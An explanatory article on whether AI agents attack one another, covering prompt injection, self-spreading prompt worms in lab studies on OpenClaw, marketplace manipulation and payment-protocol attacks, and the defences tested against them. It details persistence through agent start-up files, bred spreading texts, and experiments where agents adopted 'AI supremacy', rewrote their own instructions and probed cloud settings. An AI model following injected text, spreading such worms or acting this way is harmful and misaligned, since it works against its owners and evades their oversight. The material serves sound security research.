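# Have AI agents attacked other AI agents in real deployments, or only in demonstrations?

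## What counts as one AI agent attacking another, and as a real deployment

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and can act without anyone approving each step. A program gives the model a task, and the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a shell command or a payment. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again, until the model returns a final answer. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that goes wrong may have already sent an email or moved money by the time a person sees the error.

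Agents now take in messages, posts and add-on packages from other agents, which gives one agent a way to take over or mislead another. An *agent-to-agent attack* is an attempt to make a deployed agent act against the interests of its operator (the person or organisation it works for) through content that another agent delivers, no matter who directs that other agent. This broad definition covers both ordinary fraud that happens to pass through an agent and the more alarming possibility of agents that attack each other unprompted. People who disagree about whether such attacks happen may have different cases in mind.

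### Why text can take over an agent

A model works from a single stream of text, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the web page the agent has just fetched and the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers label the parts (user, tool output and so on) and train models to give some labels more authority than others. A web page labelled as tool output should only supply information. *Prompt injection* is text that somebody places where a model will read it, written so that the model treats it as instructions anyway. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

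Older systems had the same problem, and it was mostly solved. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how callers could whistle commands to telephone switches until control signals were moved to a separate channel in the 1980s. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent this by ensuring that the database engine never runs the form's input as commands. David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions to enforce. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats the labels and written warnings that developers add as good practice but not a hard boundary.

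Models' internal activity also provides direct evidence that the style of a text can override its label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained small classifiers to estimate from this activity which label a model is in effect applying to a piece of text. They trained the classifiers on identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that only the labels could make a difference. They then relabelled a whole conversation about gardening as user input. The passages written in the style of a model's private reasoning still registered as the model's own reasoning, at 85%, the same as under the correct labels. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

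Not every injection works on every agent. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, all but one of the models they tested uploaded the secret file in at most 2% of attempts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. OpenAI is describing its own product, but it also acknowledges that the better attacks now resemble social engineering, and it reprints an email, disguised as a follow-up on staff restructuring, that worked half the time in testing. Agents were still vulnerable in July 2026, when four research teams broke them in four different ways within ten days, by Constantin's count in *AI agent security* (2026).

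The damage a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. David C uses an old computer security term, the "confused deputy", for a program with more authority than the party whose words it acts on. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) reports the programmer Simon Willison's version, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak its owner's secrets after reading a single malicious message.

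### OpenClaw, Moltbook and ClawHub

Much of the evidence from outside laboratories concerns the OpenClaw family of software. OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine, calls an outside model such as Claude or GPT, and takes orders through messaging apps like Signal or Telegram. Users commonly connect it to their email, calendar and files. OpenClaw's official documentation page *Agent workspace* describes the agent's working folder as "not a hard sandbox", because the agent's tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the user turns sandboxing on. An attack can start with a web page. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a scenario in which researchers hid commands in a page as white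 text, and OpenClaw read them with the rest of the page.

The working folder also holds the agent's *persistent instruction files*, which OpenClaw loads into the agent's instructions at every start. The main ones are AGENTS.md, for operating rules, and SOUL.md, for persona and limits. The agent can often edit these files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages this with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and asks only that the agent tell the user about any change. Such edits help an assistant learn its owner's habits, but attackers can exploit them too. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agents with OpenClaw as its case study, points out that text injected into a start-up file survives restarts and can include a trigger that goes off later. The owner may then see odd behaviour days after the agent read the message that caused it.

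A *skill* is an add-on package that extends what an agent can do. It contains a file of written instructions and often scripts. OpenClaw users install skills from ClawHub, a public repository. Anyone with a sufficiently old account on the code-hosting site GitHub can publish there, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page. The repository runs automated checks on uploads, and signed-in users can report suspicious packages, but attackers have still used ClawHub to distribute malware.

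Moltbook is a Reddit-style social network where AI agents, most of them running OpenClaw, post, comment and vote, and humans are only supposed to watch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Schlicht says an agent checks the site about every half hour. Tran (2026) explains in *Lessons from Moltbook* that the site is well suited to prompt injection because agents constantly read and answer one another, so one agent's output becomes another's input.

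### Who directs the attack

A hypothetical example is a post on Moltbook with a request for other agents to send cryptocurrency to a certain wallet and a story about a shared fund.

A human may have told an agent to publish the post, perhaps word for word. In that case the agent only relayed a person's message, and the attack is a familiar kind of fraud, except that the victim is an AI agent. It is not evidence of how agents behave on their own.

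Or the posting agent may itself be a victim. It may have read an injected instruction in a message or a skill and be relaying it without its owner's knowledge. A human probably wrote the original text, but that person doesn't necessarily control the agent that delivers it, and may not even know the agent exists.

The remaining possibility is that the agent came up with the scheme itself. For instance, its operator might ask it to raise money, and it might decide to deceive other agents without being told to. Only a case like this would show an agent attacking another on its own initiative, and it takes the most evidence to establish. An investigator would need the agent's instructions, its memory files and a record of what it had recently read to rule out both a human's order and an injection. Even a post that no human requested can result from a human's choices, since an owner can write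 a belligerent persona into SOUL.md and then leave the agent alone.

The post alone does not settle any of this. Moltbook at first could not check whether a poster was an AI, and Tran notes that any given account could be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a script, or a person. A flaw in the site's database also exposed the tokens agents use to prove their identity, so an outsider could have posted in their names. About 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered accounts. A post that a person typed directly into the site does not meet the definition of an agent-to-agent attack, because no agent delivered it. Outsiders can seldom tell whether an agent delivered a post, so the cautious course is to treat a doubtful case as human-directed until someone produces the agent's records.

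Malicious skills are similarly hard to classify. Uploading one for agents to install is an attack on agents, but the attacker may be a person. Another agent is involved only if it wrote, published or recommended the skill.

### How far an attack gets

Reports of attacks often run together things that differ a great deal in seriousness. The same invented post can succeed at four levels.

| Level | In the invented case | What would show it |
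|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The post goes up on Moltbook | The post itself |
| Acted on by the target | One agent obeys and orders a payment | The agent's log, or a matching transaction |
| Harmful to someone | The money reaches the attacker and the owner loses it | The transaction, and the owner's word that it was unwanted |
| Passed on to further agents | The same agent reposts the request | The repost, and grounds for thinking the injection caused it |

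Evidence is harder to get for the rows below the first. Anyone can search a public site for suspicious posts and count them, so most published numbers count attempts. Finding out whether an agent acted usually requires its private log. A reply under the post that says "payment sent" is poor evidence, since a language model can write that without sending anything.

The levels do not have to occur in order, either. If an agent tries to pay from an empty wallet, it has acted on the request but no money is lost. An agent might also repost the request without paying, so that the attack spreads without yet doing any harm.

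A *prompt worm* is an injected instruction that makes an agent pass it on to other agents. Each transmission from an affected agent to a new one is a *hop*. If the repost in the example persuades a second agent to pay and repost, that is one hop, which could be a fluke; spread requires at least two in a row. Whether the spread then grows depends on the *reproduction number*, R, the average number of new agents that each affected agent affects. If R is 0.5, one affected agent leads on average to half a new one, then a quarter, and so on. The outbreak dies out after reaching an average of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) = 2 agents, including the first. If R is 1.5, ten affected agents lead on average to 15 more, and those to 22 or 23, and the numbers keep growing until few vulnerable agents remain.

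Reaching many agents is different from spreading between them. *ASTELD* notes that one malicious post on a network like Moltbook can reach many agents at once. If 500 of them read the original post and pay, the theft is serious, but no agent has passed anything on, and deleting the post ends the attack. Deleting one post does little against a worm, because every affected agent also spreads the instruction. It does even less if the instruction has been saved in the agents' start-up files, the route that *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) investigates.

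Prompt worms are easy to confuse with AI-driven computer worms, which attack machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes the best-known example, a prototype from the University of Toronto. It uses a freely downloadable language model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to find weaknesses in a computer, break in and install a copy of itself. Where it finds a machine with a suitable processor, it also sets up another copy of the model there, so the attacker pays nothing for the extra computing. The team released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, all of which they had seeded with common vulnerabilities. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and reached as many as seven generations. The AI in this worm does the attacking, and its target can be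 a machine with no AI agent, such as a printer. A prompt worm spreads through agents that read a text and follow the instructions in it, without needing a flaw in the machine's software.

### Laboratory, live test and incident

In a *laboratory* study, researchers set up both the attacking and the target agents, choose their models and permissions, and can repeat a trial hundreds of times. The software they test may be real. *AgentWorm* (2026), for example, attacks unmodified OpenClaw on a testbed that imitates the surrounding ecosystem. The result shows what OpenClaw can do under those conditions, but not how many real owners run their agents with similar permissions or whether anyone would notice and intervene.

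A *live test* is an attack that researchers run, with a harmless payload, on a platform in real use. The target agents belong to strangers who chose their own models and settings, which removes the main objection to laboratory work. But the success rate with a harmless payload is at best a rough guide to the success rate with a harmful one, since an agent that follows a post's instruction to open an unfamiliar link might still refuse to send money. A well-run live test can also never reach the third level, because the researchers make sure nobody gets hurt.

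An *incident* is an attack outside any test, on agents that people or organisations are using for their own purposes. The motives and losses are real, but the records are usually poor. The victim may not know which text caused the agent's behaviour, and hardly anyone reports an injection that an agent ignored, so we can't calculate a success rate from incidents alone.

By this standard, a deployment does not have to be important to be real. George Chalhoub, a University College London professor quoted by Nolan, called Moltbook's population "toy agents", which may be fair for many accounts. But Tran observes that many others were people's personal assistants, with standing permission to handle email, calendars and files, and an injection that such an agent picked up on Moltbook could affect how it handled all of them.

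## Laboratory worms that spread from agent to agent

Researchers have built prompt worms in laboratories since 2024. Early worms spread between programs the researchers had written themselves, but by 2026 worms were spreading between unmodified copies of OpenClaw. Some worms reached nearly every agent in the test, while others failed at the first transfer between agents. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers gave the attacker at the start of each experiment.

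### The cycle of a prompt worm

A prompt worm is text that reaches an agent through something the agent reads anyway, such as an email, a group chat, a web page or a skill. If the model treats the text as instructions, the agent follows them. The instructions usually include a payload, the task the attacker wants done, which can be anything from posting an advert to deleting files. They also tell the agent to save the text somewhere it will read again and to send it to other agents. When another agent reads the text, the process starts over.

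Storage matters because an injection that exists only in the current conversation is lost when the conversation ends. A copy in an old email returns only if the agent looks up that email, whereas the agent reads a start-up file every time it starts. On OpenClaw, the agent can write the injected text into AGENTS.md first and carry out the payload at the next start.

A failure at any stage ends that branch of the spread. If entry, execution, storage and transmission each succeed 90% of the time, the whole cycle succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

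Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) formally defined the copying in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. If G is the model and x is the worm's text, the text replicates itself when G(x) → x, meaning that the model outputs the same text it was given. In practice, the worm's text usually sits inside a longer input, between other material w and y, and the model also produces the output the attacker wanted (the payload): G(w‖x‖y) → payload‖x, where ‖ joins texts together.

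### Email assistants and message chains, 2024

Cohen and colleagues built the first such worm and called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. It targeted an email assistant that drafts replies. The assistant stores old messages in a database, and when a new one arrives, it retrieves related messages and gives them to the model as background, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker emails the worm to one user, and the assistant stores it like any other message. It has no effect until a later email causes the assistant to retrieve it. The model then follows the worm's instructions and writes a reply that contains private details from the user's mail and a copy of the worm. The recipient's assistant then stores that copy.

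In a faster variant, the researchers hid the worm in an image attachment. Here the assistant used the model's output to decide what to do with each message, and the hidden text made it forward the email immediately. Across their tests, the researchers used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that can read images.

The original tests used the authors' own emails. A January 2025 revision measured how data theft spread from one assistant to another, using 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the defunct energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in one configuration, about one in five of the messages the assistants generated compromised a new assistant.

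Cohen and colleagues wrote the assistant themselves, to avoid releasing a worm into existing products, and ran the victims as virtual machines on their laptops. This setup gave the attacker a target that stored and processed incoming mail automatically, and correspondents who all used a similar assistant. The researchers call the worm "zero-click", meaning that nobody has to open an attachment or follow a link, but the software must still store the message, retrieve it and act on it.

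*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) examines agents that hand work to one another. One agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page and passes its output down a line of others, such as a strategist, a summariser and an editor. Only the first agent sees the attacker's document. To steal data, the injected prompt has to take over that agent, then one with database access, then one that can write code to send the data out.

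Lee and Tiwari compared a self-copying prompt with a plain one that told the agent reading it to repeat an instruction to the next agent. When agents saw only part of the message history, the plain prompt had difficulty spreading past two agents. The self-copying prompt spread further, although its success rate was about 20% lower than when every agent saw the full history. When agents did see the full history, the plain prompt did about 8% better on average at data theft with more than three agents, probably because the self-copying prompt also required them to reproduce a long text. A worm is therefore most useful to an attacker who cannot reach the target agent directly.

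The same study simulated a town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the worm infected a whole town of 10 in 4.7 turns and a town of 50 in about 10.7. The larger town took little more than twice as long, as one would expect when each new carrier also spreads the infection. To spread this far, the worm had to manipulate the importance score that a model assigned to each memory at the storage stage. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by that score. The worm's text at first scored 1.9 out of 10, and the infection died out within a few turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a line addressed to the scoring model, which raised the score to 10, and the worm infected the whole town.

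The researchers started the town's outbreak by overwriting one agent's system instructions, so the attacker did not have to find a way to compromise the first agent. In the line of agents, the software automatically passed each agent's output to the next.

### Worms on OpenClaw and similar software

By 2026, researchers were testing worms on agents that people use. *AgentWorm*, first released in March 2026 as *ClawWorm*, tests ways for an infected OpenClaw agent to get an uninfected one to add the worm to its AGENTS.md file. The infected agent has up to eight turns of conversation and three attempts. It can share a link to a web page, recommend a malicious skill or paste the text into the chat. The payload collects information about the machine, wastes computing power or fetches new instructions from the attacker's website.

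The team ran every combination of route and payload 50 times on each of five models, for 2,250 trials. Four of the models were popular with OpenClaw users. The team added the fifth, Nvidia's Nemotron, to check that the result did not depend on one family of models. A trial counted as a success only if the text reached AGENTS.md, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent then sent the worm on when it answered a harmless message in a new channel. By this standard, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

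Attacks through skills succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% for pasted text and 51% for web links. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. In a separate set of 90 trials, no agent had removed the text from AGENTS.md after five restarts.

The team also ran 90 chains of up to five hops to test whether a worm sent by one agent infected the next one. Chains that used skills lasted 4.8 hops on average and those that used web links lasted 4.1, because the software delivers an identical copy each time. Chains that used pasted text lasted only 3.0 hops. In these, each agent had to write the message out again, and it gradually weakened from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion.

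The researchers infected the first agent by script and put the malicious skill in place beforehand. The test channel had no competing messages and no people who might notice something odd. *AgentWorm* acknowledges that real spread would be slower and less successful per hop for these reasons. The attack also works outside OpenClaw. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a separate program that scans skills before installing them. With the same model, the skill route on OpenClaw succeeded in 91%.

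*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, looks for ways to automate the attacker's work. Many agents run at regular intervals and check a task file. If a worm gets into that file, the model reads it at the next check without any new message from the attacker, and the agent's output can carry it into a shared chat. The researchers wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for files of this kind, and it found 31 in three open-source agent frameworks. To counter the fading of instructions that had slowed the spread of pasted text in *AgentWorm*, they used three models. One wrote candidate worms, another summarised and paraphrased them as an agent might, and a third judged whether the instructions had survived.

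The resulting worms travelled three hops both within each framework and across different frameworks, with no human involvement after the first message. It is hard to say how reliably they spread, because the study reports 100% compliance for two small, already old models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials. It also withholds the frameworks' names while their developers work on fixes. The agents all belonged to the researchers, who gave them shared Slack or Telegram channels and, for the successful attacks, permission to both write files and send messages.

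Worms can also spread through coding assistants. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, describes a demonstration called AgentHopper that used git repositories, where programmers keep shared code, to both store and transmit the worm.

### Contagious ideas in a coding team

The worms above mostly consist of instructions. In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether agents would also adopt a belief or goal from one another in ordinary conversation and then pass it on. The study came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic itself, which makes some of the models tested.

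It is hard to guess what makes a text spread from agent to agent, so the researchers developed their texts by trial and selection. A language model, Kimi K2.5, wrote variations on a pool of candidates. The researchers tested each one on a group of agents, kept those that spread best and repeated the process, typically for nine generations in this experiment.

In the first experiment, six agents worked as a team on a shared software project and could message one another privately. Five started without the idea. They took tasks from a queue, shared files and each kept a memory file. The sixth had the idea in its system prompt, along with a drive to spread it, and could only send messages. After 30 turns, the other five got an automated message that their context was about to be wiped, with a last chance to write down what mattered to them. Another model then scored each memory file from 0 to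 3. An agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, meaning that its notes clearly advocated the idea.

The team tested two ideas it considered benign (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two harmful ones (world dominance by one country and AI supremacy over humans). The benign ideas generally spread on all the models, though DeepSeek V3.2 failed to record AI welfare in its memory, apparently because it lacked the ability. AI supremacy infected agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, but none running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

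Infected teams could end up doing things unrelated to their assigned work. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but they had no email. In a run with Gemini 3 Flash, they dropped their tasks to promote AI supremacy, wrote manifestos and edited a start-up file so that the message would reappear. They also tried to write to the cloud provider's internal settings service, though such attempts occurred in only one of 20 trials. Agents much more often discussed converting or "purging" other agents who had not joined. None of this harmed anyone outside the sandbox.

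Most of this spread came directly from the first agent, which could message all five colleagues itself. In a second arrangement it could reach only one of them, who then had to persuade the rest. Adoption was low, and the idea usually stalled at the second hop, although it got through in some trials. The experiment gave the attacker an agent inside the team dedicated to spreading the idea, with a text optimized for this set-up. Getting such an agent into a company's coding team would itself be a considerable attack.

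### A chain of agents with wiped context

The second experiment in *Mind Viruses* measured onward spread. Each agent had its own sandboxed computer, an empty memory file and OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. The researchers put a bred text into one agent's SOUL.md and connected that agent to a clean one for ten turns each. Then they wiped the newly infected agent's context, leaving only its files, and connected it to another clean agent. After each exchange, a model inspected the files to judge whether the clean agent had been infected.

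At first, the ideas got distorted as they spread, because agents retold them in their own words and blended them with the helpful persona in the default SOUL.md. A text about the rights of AI systems turned into a general pact to take other minds seriously, and one about American dominance became remarks on computer hardware. The infection kept spreading, but without the ideology. The breeding process then produced texts with instructions to copy them word for word, and some of these kept their message largely intact for ten hops. Even so, no harmful ideology spread on Claude Haiku 4.5.

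Concrete actions spread better. The team bred texts for four of them: creating a file with a cryptocurrency advert, secretly altering a programming tool so that it marked every saved file, deleting files from the user's home folder, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the texts presented the action as useful maintenance or a shared tradition. However, some agents inspected the installation script before running it, and a text for stealing secrets never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5.

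An infected agent infected the other agent in 55% of its meetings when it had saved the text in SOUL.md, compared with 17% when the text was only in other files.

| Where the carrier kept the text | Infected the other agent | Carrier failed to pass it on | Target did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the gap comes from carriers that never made a proper attempt. An agent always starts with SOUL.md in its instructions, but it may never open another file, or may read it and ignore it. In meetings where the carrier made a proper attempt, the rates at which the text took hold were much closer, at 71% for SOUL.md (55 out of 77) and 55% for other files (17 out of 31). Stopping agents from editing their own start-up files would therefore remove much of the worm's ability to spread, even if agents were just as easy to persuade.

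Susceptibility varied even more between models than between files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. When the researchers planted a text in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but somewhat less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team. So a more capable model is not necessarily safer, and a model that resists an ugly ideology may still accept a harmless-looking chore. The comparison favours models that the texts were not bred on, but the researchers also bred texts directly against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found none that spread.

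An agent's instructions and task also affected infection and spread. Agents with an empty SOUL.md were infected more often. Agents with coding tasks spread the worm less, mainly because infected agents focused on the work and didn't mention it. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of what they read. Giving an agent a colourful personality did not protect it, and one playing a pirate installed the worm while staying in character.

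The texts can also change as they spread. In runs of 20 hops, all four survived, and some altered versions infected agents more often than the originals. One had gained a note naming a trusted agent as its source, and another had milder commands. For these runs the researchers deleted every file but SOUL.md between meetings, so each infection could persist only in the file from which it spreads best.

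The chain favored the attacker because the agents had little else to do, the attacker had a private conversation with each one, and the agents could edit their start-up files.

### From infection rates to the reproduction number

These rates make it possible to work out when an outbreak would grow. Suppose that an infected agent meets c clean agents before somebody cleans it up, and that each meeting passes on the infection with probability p. On average it infects

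R = c × p

new agents. Growth requires R to be above 1, so c must be greater than 1/p. For a worm in SOUL.md, 1/0.55 is about 1.8, and two meetings are enough (R = 1.1). For a worm in other files, 1/0.17 is about 5.9, so it takes six. With two meetings each, the worm in other files has an R of 0.34 and dies out after reaching an average of 1.5 agents, including the first.

| Experiment | Chance per contact | Contacts needed for growth | R with 2 contacts | R with 5 contacts |
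|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind Viruses*, SOUL.md | 55% | more than 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.75 |
| *Mind Viruses*, other files | 17% | more than 5.9 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| *AgentWorm*, Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | more than 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| *AgentWorm*, Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | more than 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Morris II, one configuration | about 20% | more than 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The meaning of "contact" varies by row: one generated email for Morris II, one meeting for *Mind Viruses*, and up to three rounds of persuasion for *AgentWorm*. In the *Mind Viruses* chain, 88% of the attempts came from carriers with the text in SOUL.md and 12% from the rest, which gives an average rate of about 50%. At that rate, two meetings per agent would put the outbreak almost exactly at the threshold.

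None of these experiments measured c in the real world. *AgentWorm* assumes five contacts per agent in each round and projects the spread through 40,000 OpenClaw agents. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per round, about 95% of all agents end up infected. If they clean up half, 37% to 58% do, depending on the model. But each projection assumes that every agent runs the same model and is as easy to infect as in the laboratory. If only a quarter of the agents a carrier meets are susceptible, the 55% rate falls to about 14%, and infections grow only if each carrier has more than seven contacts.

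A long chain of infections in the laboratory also doesn't prove that R is above 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop and divided them among the infected agents. With 20 meetings, 11 infected agents would get about two each, but two infected agents would get ten each. This keeps a weak infection going when it might otherwise die out. The design is a sensible way to test whether a text becomes less infectious over many hops, as the team intended, but it supplies contacts that a real worm would have to find. Contacts of the right kind may be scarce, since the same breeding methods failed to produce a text that spread on the team's local copy of Moltbook, and the team's search of real Moltbook posts found no clear case of sustained spread.

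### Which defences held

Written warnings are the easiest defence to add, but they have a poor record against attackers who adapt. Lee and Tiwari tried inserting a special symbol to distinguish agents' messages from the user's. This stopped every attack until the researchers rewrote the worm to neutralise the symbol, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it cut the success rate by only 5%. Together, the two measures stopped every attack, but only when the researchers had written the attacks by hand.

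*Mind Viruses* put its warning through a harder test. The warning is a single paragraph, written by a model in one go and placed at the end of SOUL.md. It tells the agent that self-spreading ideas are circulating, and that a request to do something and then pass it on is the sign of one. With the warning in place, none of the four action texts spread, and some agents persuaded the carrier to clean its own SOUL.md. The team then bred new texts to beat the warning, showing the model that wrote them full records of each failure. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had got past the first hop. In a few cases, the target agreed to perform the action but would not pass it on.

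The warning works because it targets the explicit instruction to spread, which these worms need. Every text that spread well contained one, and the bred texts that hid it more carefully stopped spreading well. This does not rule out cleverer attacks, because the team bred texts against the warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5 and did not try combining a worm with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model disregard its rules.

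*AgentWorm* found written warnings much less effective. The strictest one it tested forbade agents to change their own configuration at the request of a message, web page or skill, and it reduced the success rate only from 65% to 37%. This may be partly because the models were different and more compliant. The wording also differed, as none of the *AgentWorm* warnings told agents to be suspicious of requests to pass something on. Once the worm was in AGENTS.md, models often treated it as equally authoritative to the warning in the same file and followed whichever was more specific. Neither team tested the other's warning, so it is unclear how much the *Mind Viruses* paragraph would help against a malicious skill.

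Controls outside the model do not depend on its judgement. Restricting the commands that OpenClaw could run stopped all the payloads in *AgentWorm*, but agents still saved the worm in 75% of trials and sent it on in 70%. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox reduced the rates of saving, sending and payload execution to zero, because changes to AGENTS.md vanished at the end of each session. However, an agent in such a sandbox cannot save useful changes to the file either. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a narrower rule, in which the software tracks which files contain untrusted text and does not load them while the agent can still take risky actions. In a test on one of the researchers' three frameworks, this blocked every attack they had demonstrated. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four changes to the design of a six-agent system cut the success rate of injections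 from 31.2% to 4.2%.

*AgentWorm* also examined 50 OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub that came from active deployments or users' backups. None enabled OpenClaw's optional sandbox.

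## Simulated marketplaces and shared workspaces

A prompt worm starts with someone who wants it to spread, but agents can also clash because the people they work for want different things. A seller may profit from a sale that is bad for the buyer, and two colleagues may give their agents incompatible orders for the same server. Researchers have simulated both situations. In some simulations they wrote the attacks, and in others the agents used deception or sabotage without being asked to.

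### Scripted sellers in Magentic Marketplace

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market that Microsoft released in November 2025. Every customer and business in it has an AI agent, and the agents deal with one another through a central server. Under the protocol described in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), an agent first registers with a name and a description of its service, then asks the server which actions are available. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, proposing an order, paying and collecting incoming messages. Only customers' agents can search or pay. A business's agent waits until a customer's agent contacts it, then answers questions and proposes an order at a price.

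The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, which were Mexican restaurants and home-improvement contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent has to find out which restaurants offer all of this and what they charge. The benefit to the customer is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V is the value of a fully satisfactory purchase, set at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $10 on average, buying them for $10 at the right restaurant gains the customer $10 (20 − 10). Buying them at a restaurant without live music loses $10 (0 − 10).

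To test manipulation, the researchers planted text in a business's description. They tried five kinds:

- false credentials, such as a Michelin Guide listing
- invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings about contaminated food at nearby restaurants
- a fake system instruction telling customers' agents always to choose this restaurant
- a fake emergency alert saying that a named competitor had closed over E. coli and that the FBI was investigating the others for card fraud

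They then measured the average number of payments, out of a possible three, that went to the manipulating business. When prompt injections were used on GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, all three payments often went to the manipulator. The two open models also paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented popularity. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, typically sending the manipulator fewer than one of the three payments. Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the manipulation, whereas with Gemini the emergency alert cut the average number of payments to honest businesses to 1.6 in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14B completed too few purchases for its results to mean much. A caption in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's online summary, calls GPT-4.1 much more vulnerable than Gemini, but the chart above it shows GPT-4o, so the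 caption probably names the wrong model.

Sellers could also gain an advantage without deceiving anyone, by replying first. Depending on the model and market, customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Replying quickly helped sellers more than making a better offer, even with models that ignored false credentials.

### Payment protocols and newer models

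Later studies found that a seller's text can still steer many newer agents. These studies used different set-ups, so they do not show how newer models would do in Magentic Marketplace.

Several of these studies test the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents buy things for people. In a typical AP2 purchase, the user's shopping agent asks merchants' agents for products and receives a list with descriptions the merchants wrote. The shopping agent assembles a cart, which the user approves. Digital signatures prove what the user authorised and that nobody changed the order afterwards, but not whether a merchant's text misled the shopping agent while it was choosing.

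In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta exploited this gap in an AP2 shopping agent they built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the agent for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without the instruction. In six of the ten trials with the instruction, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The signatures were valid every time, though the test covered only one shopping task and one model.

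In the most extensive test, from September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman attacked Google's unmodified sample implementation of AP2 in three ways, all through text from a malicious merchant (*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*). In the first attack, a product description told the shopping agent to look up another user's payment methods. In the second, it told the agent to alter the cart, for instance by adding an item. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default in AP2's sample agents, the first attack succeeded in 90% of 50 trials and the second in 56%. The researchers had by then reworded the attacks twice to make them work better. The original wordings succeeded in 32% and 14% of trials.

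The third attack used false statements rather than instructions. For example, the merchant claimed that the cheaper of two suitable products had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one.

| Model | Recommended the more expensive product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
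| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

All 17 Google models in the test fell for the claim at least 23% of the time. Newer or more capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the older 2.5 version, and the larger Pro models did little better. Claude Opus 5 treated the claim as something to check. It asked the merchant about availability, suggested a third product or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand.

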